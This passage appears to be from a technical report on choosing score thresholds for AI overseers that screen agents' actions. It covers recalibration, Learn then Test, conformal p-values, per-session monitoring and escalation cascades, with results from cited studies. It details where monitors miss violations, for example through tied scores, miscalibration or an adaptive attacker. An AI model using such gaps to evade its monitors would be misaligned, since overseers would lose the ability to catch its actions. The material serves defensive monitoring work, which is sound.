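Recalibrated scores are useful when the costs may change or differ between actions. If the cost ratio in the running case fell from 20 to 5, the threshold on recalibrated scores would become 1/6 without any new labels. The matching raw threshold would move from 0.0025 to about 0.038, but finding that value requires knowing the shape of the distortion. Keeping the old threshold would give a loss of about 566, compared with about 407 for the new one and 500 for accepting everything.

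A developer with one fixed cost ratio doesn't need the curve. They can calculate the loss on the labelled sample at every possible raw threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest loss. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distorted, and errors far from the threshold don't matter. Flores and colleagues add that if the base rate is uncertain, the scores need to be well calibrated over the whole range of thresholds that the possible base rates imply, which favours recalibration.

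When the threshold is tuned directly, only a few labelled cases determine the result. Between one violation's score and the next, raising the threshold only removes false rejects. The threshold with the lowest loss on any sample is therefore exactly at the score of one of its violations, unless rejecting nothing gives a lower loss. With 20 violations there are at most 21 candidates, and one unusual case may determine which is chosen. Platt scaling uses all the labels to fit its line, so it is usually more stable if the line is roughly the right shape.

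Rafe and Das show that a tuned threshold can be misleading. For each crash question, they tuned a threshold to get the best F1 on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. F1 seemed to rise by 0.42 on the question about seat belts and by 0.16 on the question about intentional crashes. But each question had only five positive labels, and the results varied so much between splits that they attributed the gains to noise. None of the ten questions with stable results gained as much as 0.05.

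### What recalibration did to costs in one audit

Brom's October 2026 audit of typed decision models measured the effect of temperature scaling in money-like units. It compared Jev with several versions of Laya on 2,000 Portuguese requests and the same 2,000 in English from MASSIVE, a public collection of requests to voice assistants. Each model had to pick the one option out of five that matched what the user wanted. Brom used the first 1,000 requests to fit temperatures and choose thresholds, and the other 1,000 to measure results.

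The software acted on an answer if the model's confidence in it exceeded a threshold, and otherwise sent the request to a person. A review cost 1 unit, and a wrong automatic action cost 10 or 100. If a wrong action costs 10, acting on an answer with confidence c has an expected cost of (1 − c) × 10, which is less than the cost of a review when c is above 0.9. If a wrong action costs 100, the threshold is 0.99. These thresholds differ slightly from those the running case's formula would give, because a review costs 1 whether or not the answer was wrong.

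| Model and language | Cost ratio | Cost per item, raw scores | Cost per item after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 10 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Laya multilingual, Portuguese | 100 to 1 | 3.04 | 1.28 |
| Laya English, English | 100 to 1 | 0.83 | 1.01 |

For comparison, sending every request to a person would cost 1.00 per item. At 10 to 1, the multilingual model's raw scores saved almost nothing over full review, while temperature scaling saved about a fifth. At 100 to 1, temperature scaling cut the cost of using the raw scores by more than half, but it still cost more than full review.

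In the last row, temperature scaling did harm. Laya English was underconfident on average, so the fitted temperature of 0.75 sharpened its scores, and its ECE fell from 0.059 to 0.047. But sharpening also pushed more answers above 0.99, and the software acted on five wrong answers instead of one. A single fitted temperature depends mostly on the bulk of the cases, while an extreme cost ratio puts the threshold in the tail. Four extra errors in 1,000 requests are weak evidence, as Brom acknowledges, but a developer with an extreme cost ratio should check calibration near the threshold separately.

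Tuning the threshold directly was no safer in the tail. One test used a version of Laya that Brom had fine-tuned on the task, with a cost ratio of 100 to 1. The threshold that minimised cost on the first 1,000 requests gave a cost of 0.90 per item on the rest, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold. The model made so few errors that a handful of them determined the tuned threshold. At 10 to 1, where more errors affect the threshold, direct tuning did slightly better than the formula for Jev in Portuguese, with a cost of 0.234 against 0.248.

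Brom also warns against choosing the temperature to minimise cost. The threshold formula assumes calibrated probabilities, and a temperature tuned to one cost ratio will generally distort them. The temperature should be the one that minimises log loss, and the costs should affect only the threshold.

### Faults that neither route repairs

Neither recalibrating the scores nor moving the threshold can fix a poor ranking. In one question, Rafe and Das asked Jev whether a vehicle had a defect, and Jev found only 54% of the reports that mentioned one. Recalibration worsened the ECE slightly, from 0.032 to 0.034, and tuning the threshold didn't improve F1. The better of two frontier language models reached an F1 of 0.99 on the same reports with the same instructions, compared with Jev's 0.69. The reports evidently contained the information needed, so the remedy was a different model or perhaps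 a different question.

Tied scores are another limit. Jev rounds to two decimals, and in 2.4 million answers about crash reports it never returned a value below 0.01. If the overconfident overseer in the running case rounded the same way, every score under 0.015 would appear as 0.01, and the developer couldn't separate scores at the ideal raw threshold of 0.0025. The developer could reject everything or start rejecting at 0.02, for a loss of about 1,319 instead of 1,197. Recalibration could replace the 0.01 with the true share of violations in that group, about 0.6%, but the software would still accept actions in the group with a true risk of up to 11%.

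Rounding causes a similar problem at the top of the scale. In about three quarters of its answers in Brom's audit, Jev gave exactly 1.00 to one option and 0 to the others. The log-odds of those scores are infinite, so temperature scaling can't change them, and Brom used Jev's scores as they were.

A single curve also can't correct distortions that differ between groups. After temperature scaling, the multilingual Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, though probably not by that much. Distortions can also differ between question formats. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev slightly underconfident on single yes-or-no questions but too likely to say yes when several labels could apply to the same text.

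### Separate thresholds for groups

If the software can identify an action's group, the developer can fit a separate curve or threshold for each group. For example, the database commands and file edits in the previous section all scored 0.05. Separate recalibration would give the commands 0.09 and the edits 0.01, so the usual threshold would reject only the commands.

Recalibrating the scores or moving the threshold works only if the overseer ranks responses well enough within each group. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with a benchmark's own scorer for responses to harmful requests. On responses from GPT-3.5, the two had the same AUROC, but Jev agreed less with human labels, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.67 against the benchmark scorer's 0.79. The best possible threshold for that group raised Jev's agreement only to 0.69. Scorers with the same AUROC can differ in this way because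 two ROC curves can enclose the same area and still differ at the point where the decision is made.

The main drawback of separate thresholds is the number of labels they need. At a base rate of 1%, finding 20 violations in a group takes about 2,000 random labels, so ten groups would need about 20,000. Brom's audit had too few, with 1,000 labelled requests spread over 59 predicted intents, or about 17 per intent. Thresholds chosen separately for each intent to reach 99% accuracy among accepted answers missed that target in 34% to 85% of random splits. Under a more cautious rule, no threshold qualified, so no answers were accepted.

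Choosing which cases to label by their scores reduces the labeling needed to find violations. Rafe and Das sampled reports from five score ranges instead of drawing them at random from the whole collection, then weighted the labels to represent that collection. They obtained 419 positive labels, whereas a random sample of the same size would have produced about 65. Because the weights were uneven, the 2,416 labels were only as informative as about 1,265 equally weighted ones for estimating overall rates, but that loss seems acceptable when violations are scarce.

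A compromise that needs fewer labels is to fit one slope β for all groups and a separate intercept α for each. This assumes that the groups differ in how high their scores are but not in how extreme they are. Ten violations in a group are then usually enough to estimate its odds to within a factor of two. If two groups' true odds at the same score differ by less than that, splitting them is hardly worth the labeling effort.

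## Choose a threshold that will hold on new cases

A developer picks a threshold using labelled cases and then applies it to unlabelled ones. A threshold that only just meets its target on the labelled sample has roughly an even chance of missing it on new cases. Two procedures, Learn then Test and conformal p-values, leave a margin for chance and give a limit on how often the result can still go wrong.

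### Why just meeting the target isn't enough

Suppose the developer in the running case wants a false omission rate of at most 0.5% and labels 2,000 random actions. If the developer picks the highest threshold at which the observed rate is within this budget, the true rate may still exceed it. About 1,940 of the actions fall below that threshold, and so few of them are violations that chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 0.16 percentage points, a third of the budget.

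The rule raises the threshold until the observed rate reaches the limit. The true rate is therefore also close to the limit, and exceeds it about half the time. Brom offers this as a heuristic argument and then measures how often it happens. Wherever the target was hard enough to matter, a threshold chosen this way missed it in 39% to 53% of simulated labelled samples. More labels make the overshoot smaller but not much rarer, because the rule still stops right at the limit.

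### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a false-omission budget, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose the budget α and the probability δ of wrongly certifying a threshold, here 0.5% and 0.10.
2. List the candidate thresholds and fix their order before looking at the labelled sample. The lowest threshold comes first, because it accepts only the actions that look safest.
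3. For each candidate, count the accepted actions N and the violations K among them. The p-value is the probability of finding K or fewer violations if the true rate were exactly α: p = Σ C(N, k) αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to K.
4. If p is at most δ, certify the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first p above δ.

The table shows this procedure applied to an invented sample of 2,000 actions from the running case, 20 of which are violations. It lists p-values for all seven candidates, although the procedure stops at the third.

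| Score threshold | Accepted | Violations accepted | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,472 | 2 | 0.14% | 0.02 | certified |
| 0.01 | 1,669 | 3 | 0.18% | 0.03 | certified |
| 0.02 | 1,810 | 5 | 0.28% | 0.11 | fails, stop |
| 0.03 | 1,868 | 6 | 0.32% | 0.18 | not tested |
| 0.048 | 1,917 | 8 | 0.42% | 0.38 | not tested |
| 0.065 | 1,940 | 9 | 0.46% | 0.50 | not tested |
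| 0.10 | 1,963 | 11 | 0.56% | 0.72 | not tested |

The obvious rule would choose a threshold of 0.065, where the true rate almost exactly equals the budget. Learn then Test certifies nothing above 0.01. A threshold of 0.02 fails even though its observed rate is little more than half the budget, because a true rate of 0.5% would produce five or fewer violations 11% of the time.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold has a true false omission rate of at most α. The probability refers to the draw of the labelled sample, so at δ = 0.10 about one developer in ten could still end up with a bad threshold. This guarantee holds only if the labelled and future actions are independent draws from the same stream. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even good, though if the overseer is poor, no threshold will be certified.

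Testing many thresholds is safe because the procedure stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Without a fixed order, the developer could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With seven candidates, each p-value would have to be below 0.014, and the developer could not certify any threshold from this sample.

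The guarantee increases the loss here. A threshold of 0.01 has an actual false omission rate of only 0.19%, but it wrongly rejects about 1,571 of the 10,000 actions and has a loss of 1,888, compared with 1,216 at 0.065. With 20,000 labelled actions and counts close to their expected values, the procedure would certify 0.03 and the loss would be about 1,248. Learn then Test does not use the cost ratio, so a developer who only wants to minimize the loss should usually keep the cost threshold.

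Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to test other average losses, as long as each loss can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their method can also apply several limits at once. For example, a developer could cap both the false omission rate and the share of acceptable actions rejected, and the procedure would certify only thresholds that meet both caps.

### How many labels a guarantee needs

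Even a perfect record on a small sample proves little. If none of the N accepted cases is a violation, the p-value is (1 − α)ᴺ, so certification needs at least

N = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

accepted cases, rounded up. The table gives this minimum at δ = 0.10 and shows how much one violation raises it.

| Budget for the false omission rate | Accepted cases needed with no violation | With one violation |
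|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 388 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 3,889 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | about 38,900 |

Only accepted cases count towards these minimums, so the labelled sample has to be larger. Lowering δ to 0.05 raises the minimum for a 1% budget from 230 to 299.

A threshold is easy to certify when the error limit is loose. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) set a 10% limit on the error rate among kept answers and used 400 labelled items to choose a threshold. The Learn then Test method certified a threshold in 98% of random splits, and the true error rate exceeded the limit in 2.1%.

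In the running case, a threshold that accepts fewer than 460 actions can't pass a 0.5% budget, whatever their labels. If such a threshold comes first in the sequence, the procedure stops before certifying anything. Messoudi and Mansar therefore drop candidate thresholds that accept too few cases.

A few errors among the safest-looking items can stop the sequence just as early. *ThinkJev* (2026) tested thresholds for letting a fast model answer without further reasoning. At a 5% limit, one model could answer 24.5% of the test decisions, with an error rate of 3.9%. At 1%, no threshold could be certified for any of the three Qwen3.5 models. One partial remedy, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them, which helps if the errors cluster at the very bottom of the scale.

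When violations are very rare and very harmful, checking a threshold takes a discouraging number of labels. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than one accepted action in 10,000 is a violation, someone has to label 23,025 accepted actions and find no violations. Even if the true rate were half that limit, a sample of that size would contain no violations only about 32% of the time.

An average over all accepted cases can also look settled long before the results for difficult cases do. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated a medical risk model that decides which patients to refer. A test on the whole population could stop after a median of 500 to 13,585 patients, because the low-risk majority is easy to classify. A test that required certainty about the patients who might be referred needed a median of about 42,000 to 66,000 when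 2% of patients had the event. When 0.5% had it, the test usually reached the simulation's limit of 640,000.

Testing the miss rate instead needs fewer labels. If an overseer catches 45 out of 45 collected violations at a fixed threshold, its miss rate is at most 5%, again with δ = 0.10. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, at most about five accepted actions in a million are violations. This argument assumes a base rate and depends on the collected violations resembling real ones, so it is weaker against an attacker who adapts. If one violation would be catastrophic, rejecting that whole type of action, whatever the score, seems safer than relying on a threshold nobody can certify.

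### A threshold from acceptable cases only

Violations are hard to collect, but acceptable actions are plentiful. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case among labelled ones, can use acceptable cases alone to limit the false-alarm rate. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to phishing filters. The developer scores n acceptable cases that played no part in building the overseer. A new item with score s then gets the p-value

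p = (1 + number of the n cases scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

and the software rejects the item if p is at most the target α. A small p-value means that few acceptable cases look this suspicious. It isn't the probability of a violation, and a threshold for it has nothing to do with the cost threshold of 0.048.

With 1,000 acceptable actions and a target of 1%, the software rejects an item only if at most nine of the 1,000 score as high or higher. This is the same as setting a raw threshold just above the tenth-highest score. In the running example, that threshold is near 0.13, and the overseer catches 37 violations with a loss of about 1,355. A 1% target requires at least 99 acceptable cases, because the smallest possible p-value with n cases is 1/(n + 1).

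With this threshold, the software rejects a new acceptable item with probability at most α. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new item could swap places with any of the labelled acceptable items without changing the probabilities. It does not limit how many violations the overseer misses.

The probability here averages over labelled samples as well as new items. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy a company with a single sample, since an unlucky sample can leave the false-alarm rate too high for as long as the threshold is in use. With 1,000 acceptable cases and continuous scores, the average false-alarm rate is almost exactly 1%, but the rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of samples, so the chance of failure is again close to even.

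Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that hold for a given sample with probability 1 − δ, for every target at once. For one fixed target, a binomial calculation is enough. If the software rejects an item only when at most five of the 1,000 acceptable cases score as high, the true rate of rejecting acceptable items is at most 1% with probability above 90%. This extra assurance lowers the average rate to about 0.6%, so the software also detects fewer unacceptable items.

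Bista and colleagues varied the number of acceptable emails in their phishing study. A fine-tuned classifier's false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with both 100 and 1,000 emails, but the rate's standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend at least 1,000.

### Two comparisons of threshold rules

In their six-dataset study, Messoudi and Mansar tested three rules for setting the threshold. The naive rule sets it equal to the budget. The empirical rule uses the highest threshold that meets the budget on the labelled sample. The third rule was Learn then Test, with δ = 0.10. They tested six budgets on each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, for a total of 282 settings, with 250 to 1,051 labelled cases for choosing each threshold. If a rule yielded no usable threshold, the software rejected everything.

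| Rule | Settings with a measurable test rate | Over budget on test data | Mean excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The empirical rule exceeded the budget most often but usually by little, as expected for a rule that targets the limit exactly. The naive rule exceeded it less often but by far more, because it doesn't correct wrong scores. The test sets were small, so some of these excesses, including some of the 12 for Learn then Test, may be due to chance.

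Learn then Test returned no threshold in the other 129 settings. It certified only 10 of the 47 combinations at a 5% budget. At 50%, it certified 36, although that budget hardly limits anything when about half the items are violations. Learn then Test can also be less cautious than the naive rule. On a set of harmful and harmless prompts with a 15% budget, Jev accepted 69% of the harmless prompts under the naive rule and 97% under Learn then Test, with a false omission rate of 12.8%, still within the budget.

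A missing certificate can mean a poor overseer or too few labels. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) suggests a quick way to tell which. If the observed rate is over the budget, the overseer is the likely problem and more labels won't help. If the observed rate meets the budget but the statistical test fails, there are probably too few labels. Messoudi and Mansar's small model Kev had the first problem, and fine-tuning raised its number of certified settings from 13 to 31 out of 36.

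Brom's audit measures more directly how often each rule fails. He treated a fixed collection of labelled items as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, and used each rule to set a threshold on each sample. The target was a minimum accuracy among the answers the software acted on without review, which limits errors in the same way as a false-omission budget. A rule passed an evaluation if its thresholds missed the target in no more than 5% of the samples.

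In 190 such evaluations, choosing the threshold by its observed accuracy broke the promise 147 times, while Learn then Test never did. But a sample that yielded no threshold counted as a kept promise, so Learn then Test achieved this partly by declining to decide. For Jev, the software decided an average of 659 of every 1,000 items under the simple rule and 478 under Learn then Test. For the released versions of Laya, the averages were 277 and 89.

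Brom also tried a Bayesian rule that requires a 95% probability that the accuracy is above the target, but searches all the thresholds instead of stopping at the first failure. It let the overseer decide more items than Learn then Test did in 128 evaluations, and never fewer. Its promise clearly failed to hold in one evaluation, and six others were too close to call. That may be a good trade for a developer who wants fewer reviews and has made no formal commitment.

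With only 250 labelled items and a target of 99% accuracy, none of the cautious rules returned a threshold for any model. The simple rule did, but its threshold missed the target in 50% to 65% of the splits. These results apply to new items from the same population. On items from outside the sample, even Learn then Test failed to meet its guarantee in two of six checks.

### When the overseer uses only a few scores

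A certified threshold can fall only between scores that the overseer gives. Bista and colleagues tested this on 39,935 public emails, about half of them phishing or spam. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude returned only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o 10, while a fine-tuned BERT classifier, a much smaller model, returned 1,176.

Bista and colleagues aimed to reject at most 1% of legitimate emails. For Claude, they set thresholds on the raw scores, on scores recalibrated with temperature scaling, and on scores recalibrated with isotonic regression. All three thresholds gave the same labels, catching 93.8% of the bad emails but wrongly rejecting 4.0% of the legitimate ones. Recalibration changed the values of Claude's 11 distinct scores but couldn't separate emails that shared a score. The conformal threshold was a higher score, which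 lowered false rejects to 0.8% and the share of bad emails caught to 87.5%.

Tied scores probably caused the 4.0% rate of wrong rejections. If the 99th percentile of the legitimate scores is a value that many emails share, a threshold at that value rejects them all. Bad luck in the sample doesn't explain the rate, because the set used to choose the first three thresholds held about 1,700 legitimate emails. A rule that wrongly rejects 4% should have flagged about 68 of them, four times what the target allows. Counting the legitimate emails at or above each score would have revealed the problem without conformal theory, so the comparison somewhat overstates the conformal method's advantage.

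A coarse scale of scores can make a threshold miss many bad emails. GPT-4o's conformal threshold wrongly rejected only 0.1% of legitimate emails, well under the target, but it caught 56.4% of the bad ones instead of 88.7% because no score was available for a threshold in between. Averaging three runs with some randomness in the model's output produced 105 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A single run with randomness caught only 28.5%, so the improvement depended on averaging.

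Breaking ties at random is another way to use the whole budget. It raised GPT-4o's detection to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the emails were then labeled at random, and the same email could get different labels on different days. Averaging several runs, or using token probabilities where the model provides them, seems easier to defend for an overseer that blocks actions.

### Checking the same session many times

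The guarantees so far cover one decision per item. An overseer that watches an agent checks it after every step, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Even at the 0.4% rate at which Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks tool calls, a session of 100 harmless calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block.

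Errors within a session usually aren't independent, since an agent working on something unusual may look suspicious at every step. The true error rate per session is often lower than a formula that assumes independence would give, but nobody can calculate it from the rate per check, so the developer has to set the threshold for the session as a whole.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to do this for an image generator checked at many steps. One divides the target by the number of checks. A 1% target over 50 checks leaves 0.02% for each check, and a conformal p-value can get that low only with at least 4,999 acceptable sessions. The other takes the highest score in each acceptable session and computes the conformal threshold from those maxima. A session triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so one calculation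 covers all the checks, and the minimum drops to 99 acceptable sessions.

Each labelled case is now a complete session, so a thousand steps from 20 sessions count as only 20 cases, but the steps within a session may depend on each other in any way. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for agents that choose each action based on earlier results, if complete sessions are exchangeable. A threshold set on short sessions will still give too many false alarms if later sessions run longer.

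*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on language models as they wrote. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed level, which is equivalent to a violation score rising above a threshold. The paper sets this level in two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate per sequence within the target on average over possible labelled samples, by requiring (false alarms + 1) / (safe sequences + 1) to be at or below the target. This is the conformal rule applied to each sequence's worst score. The second uses an upper confidence bound to keep the rate within the target for all but a share δ of possible labelled samples.

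*E-valuator* (2025) is the more elaborate alternative. At each step it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failed sequence than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. If the ratio were known exactly, an alarm level of 1/α (100 for a 1% target) would limit false alarms to α however long the sequence ran. In practice, a separate model has to estimate the ratio at each step.

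Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on step-by-step mathematics and on harmful conversations. Both simple thresholds kept false alarms at the intended level. The version of *E-valuator* with the fixed alarm level exceeded its false-alarm limit on one model's mathematics when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%, presumably because the estimated ratios were wrong. The *E-valuator* monitors caught more of the incorrect solutions, but later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a solution on average, and an early alarm matters if the purpose is to stop an agent before it does damage.

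The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With false alarms near 30%, monitors caught more than 90% of the incorrect solutions when they used a model trained to check mathematical steps, but only about half when they used the token probabilities of the model that wrote the solutions.

A developer who worries more about missed violations can limit those instead. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on unsafe sequences only and choose the least sensitive threshold that keeps the share of those sequences that raise no alarm below a limit. *E-valuator* does not guarantee a limit on misses. The limit held in Schirmer and colleagues' tests, but tight limits caused many false alarms. The calculation also needs labelled unsafe sessions, at least 99 to hold the average miss rate to 1%, and a developer whose agents rarely misbehave may not have that many.

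## Send doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model

With a single threshold, the software has to accept or reject every action, even when both choices have a high expected loss. It can instead refer such actions to a reviewer, either a person or a stronger model. The review range is the interval of scores in which referral has a lower expected loss than accepting or rejecting.

### Deriving the review range

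Suppose the reviewer is always right and each review costs C_R, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. For an action with probability p of being a violation, accepting has an expected cost of p × C_FA, rejecting (1 − p) × C_FR, and reviewing C_R. Comparing the three gives the rule:

accept when p < C_R / C_FA

reject when p > 1 − C_R / C_FR

review in between

The range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end, which requires C_R < C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR). In the running case the right-hand side is 20/21, or about 0.95. This is the expected loss from labelling a case at the single threshold of 0.048, where that loss is highest, so review is never worthwhile if C_R exceeds this value.

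If a review counts as a loss of 0.2, a false reject is as bad as five reviews. The software then accepts actions that score below 0.01, rejects those that score above 0.8, and sends the rest to review. The branch deletion has a sound score of 0.12, so it goes to review. Accepting it would bring an average loss of 2.4, and rejecting it 0.88.

In the running case, the software refers 1,652 of the 10,000 actions to the reviewer, and 82 of those are violations. Wrongly accepted violations fall from 42 to 16, and wrongly rejected actions fall from 356 to almost none. The reviews cost 330 and the remaining errors cost 318, for a total of about 648, compared with 1,197 without a reviewer.

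When both errors are equally bad, the referral range is symmetric around 0.5. This is Chow's rule from 1970, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. Using the same minimum confidence for both verdicts, and referring anything below it, also assumes the errors are equally bad. That assumption fits poorly when wrongly approving an action is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, because an overseer that is 95% confident an action is acceptable should still refer it.

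### Reviewers who make mistakes

Let h be the share of violations the reviewer catches and f the share of acceptable actions the reviewer wrongly rejects. A review now costs C_R + p(1 − h) × C_FA + (1 − p)f × C_FR on average. Doctors face the same problem when they choose between treating a patient, ordering an imperfect test and doing nothing. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the thresholds for that choice, which go back to Pauker and Kassirer's work of 1980. In the notation used here they are:

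lower end = (f × C_FR + C_R) / (f × C_FR + h × C_FA)

upper end = ((1 − f) × C_FR − C_R) / ((1 − f) × C_FR + (1 − h) × C_FA)

The table applies them to the running case. Its last column shows the loss if the developer keeps the range that suits a perfect reviewer.

| Reviewer | Best review range | Reviews | Loss | Loss with a range of 0.01 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 1,197 | – |
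| Perfect | 0.010 to 0.80 | 1,652 | 648 | 648 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly rejects 5% | 0.014 to 0.25 | 1,237 | 854 | 890 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly rejects 10% | 0.021 to 0.10 | 721 | 1,074 | 1,296 |

The upper end of the range moves most, because sending a probable violation to a reviewer who might let it through risks a loss of 20 to save at most 1. With the weakest reviewer and the wrong range, the developer would do better with no reviewer.

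Review is worthwhile only if C_R is below (h − f) × C_FA × C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR). When C_R is 0.2, h − f has to exceed 0.21. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so review by people like them would not be worthwhile at that C_R even if they never raised a false alarm.

The formulas also assume that the reviewer is equally good on every action, but the cases an overseer finds hard are often hard for the reviewer too. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had small models judge whether students' explanations of mathematics met a criterion, and passed their low-confidence verdicts to larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance-corrected agreement with human experts (Cohen's kappa) of 0.819 on all 2,100 decisions, but only 0.471 on the 139 that Claude Haiku 4.5 referred. Some of that drop may come from the labels,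 because confidence was lower where the experts disagreed with one another. A developer should still measure h and f on referred cases, since figures for the whole stream will overstate how well the reviewer does on them.

### A fixed number of reviews

Many teams have a fixed review capacity and can't buy reviews one at a time. Suppose the 10,000 actions arrive in one day and the reviewers can handle 100. The software should then refer the 100 actions for which a review avoids the largest expected loss. With a perfect reviewer, the loss avoided is the smaller of p × C_FA and (1 − p) × C_FR, which is largest when p equals the single threshold of 0.048.

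In the running case, the best 100 actions to review have scores between about 0.047 and 0.061, and reviewing them avoids a loss of about 95. Reviewing the 100 highest-scoring actions avoids a loss of only about 68. The software would have rejected all of those, so the reviewer can approve acceptable actions but can't catch any violations the software missed. Choosing the 100 actions with scores closest to 0.5 selects nearly the same actions as choosing the highest-scoring ones.

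The least useful of the best 100 reviews still avoids a loss of 0.94. If a review actually adds a loss of only 0.2, the team is much too small, and adding reviewers would reduce the total loss up to 1,652 reviews a day. In practice actions arrive one by one, so the developer has to set the review range from earlier days' scores and decide what happens when the queue is full.

### What miscalibration does to the range

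Both ends of the range depend on accurate scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has. It instead picks two points on the ROC curve, subject to limits on how many cases the classifier may refer.

For the overseer that doubles its log-odds, a stated score of 0.01 corresponds to a true probability of 0.09. With a perfect reviewer and a referral range of 0.01 to 0.8, the software refers about 195 actions instead of 1,652 and accepts 56 violations instead of 16. The loss is about 1,158, so overconfidence removes nearly all the benefit of having a reviewer. An overseer that halves its log-odds is underconfident. It refers about 9,040 actions, and the loss rises to about 1,808, nearly all of it from reviews.

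Overconfidence is harder to notice. The reviewer never sees the 56 accepted violations, so the record of referred cases can look excellent while the software lets most violations through. Detecting the problem requires labels on accepted actions, for example from a small random sample.

Burleigh's small models had faults of both kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values, which averaged 0.98 even on decisions that divided the experts. Even with the best threshold on those values, the cascade's agreement was 0.783, below the larger model's 0.810. GPT-5.4-nano was underconfident, so the chosen threshold sent 47% of its decisions to the larger model. Agreement held up, but the saving was only 49%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose confidence best separated its errors from its correct decisions, sent 7% to the larger model and saved 76%.

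### Stronger models as reviewers

A cascade is a sequence of judges that each pass their doubtful cases to a judge that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The first judge is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and takes very little compute to run. Two thresholds on the probe's output determine which requests go to a language model. The best combinations of the two judges made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, but referring more requests than those combinations did raised the error again. A fallible reviewer would produce this pattern, because beyond some point it overturns more correct verdicts than wrong ones. However, the differences are small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

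If a cascade refers too many cases, the first judge may be poor or its thresholds may be in the wrong place. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes. Using the labels for every item, they calculate the largest share of items that the first judge's scores could settle at a given accuracy, then compare it with the share the system actually settled. The system needs a better first judge if that maximum is low, and better thresholds if it falls well short of the maximum. The four systems they tested had both problems. "Accuracy" in their benchmark means agreement with the expensive model, so it doesn't count that model's own mistakes.

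Reading more material does not necessarily make a second review stronger. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026), an overseer first judged a short stretch of an agent's proposed actions, and uncertain cases went to a second reading that covered a longer stretch. This measurably beat a single reading in only two of six settings, even though the thresholds were tuned on the test data.

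### Cascades that guarantee agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of judges that choose the better of two answers, with a guarantee on how often the verdicts match the majority of human annotators. It works as follows:

1. The cheapest judge sees a few examples of one annotator's preferences and gives a probability for each answer. It repeats this with examples from other annotators. The averaged probability of the favoured answer is its confidence, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree.
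2. A test like Learn then Test sets the confidence the judge needs, using 500 human-labelled pairs.
3. Pairs below that threshold go to the next judge, whose own threshold comes only from labelled pairs that the earlier judges passed on. The judges share the permitted failure probability δ equally.
4. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no verdict.

On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement and a δ of 0.10, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. It gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs, and more than half of those verdicts came from models cheaper than GPT-4. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold set as if its stated probabilities were accurate, gave verdicts on 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of splits.

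How much a cascade saves depends on what it is compared with. In *Trust or Escalate*, the cascade cost about 40% less than GPT-4 on a set of chatbot conversations when both used five simulated annotators, but 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one simulated annotator, the cascade cost a third less than a single GPT-4 call, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

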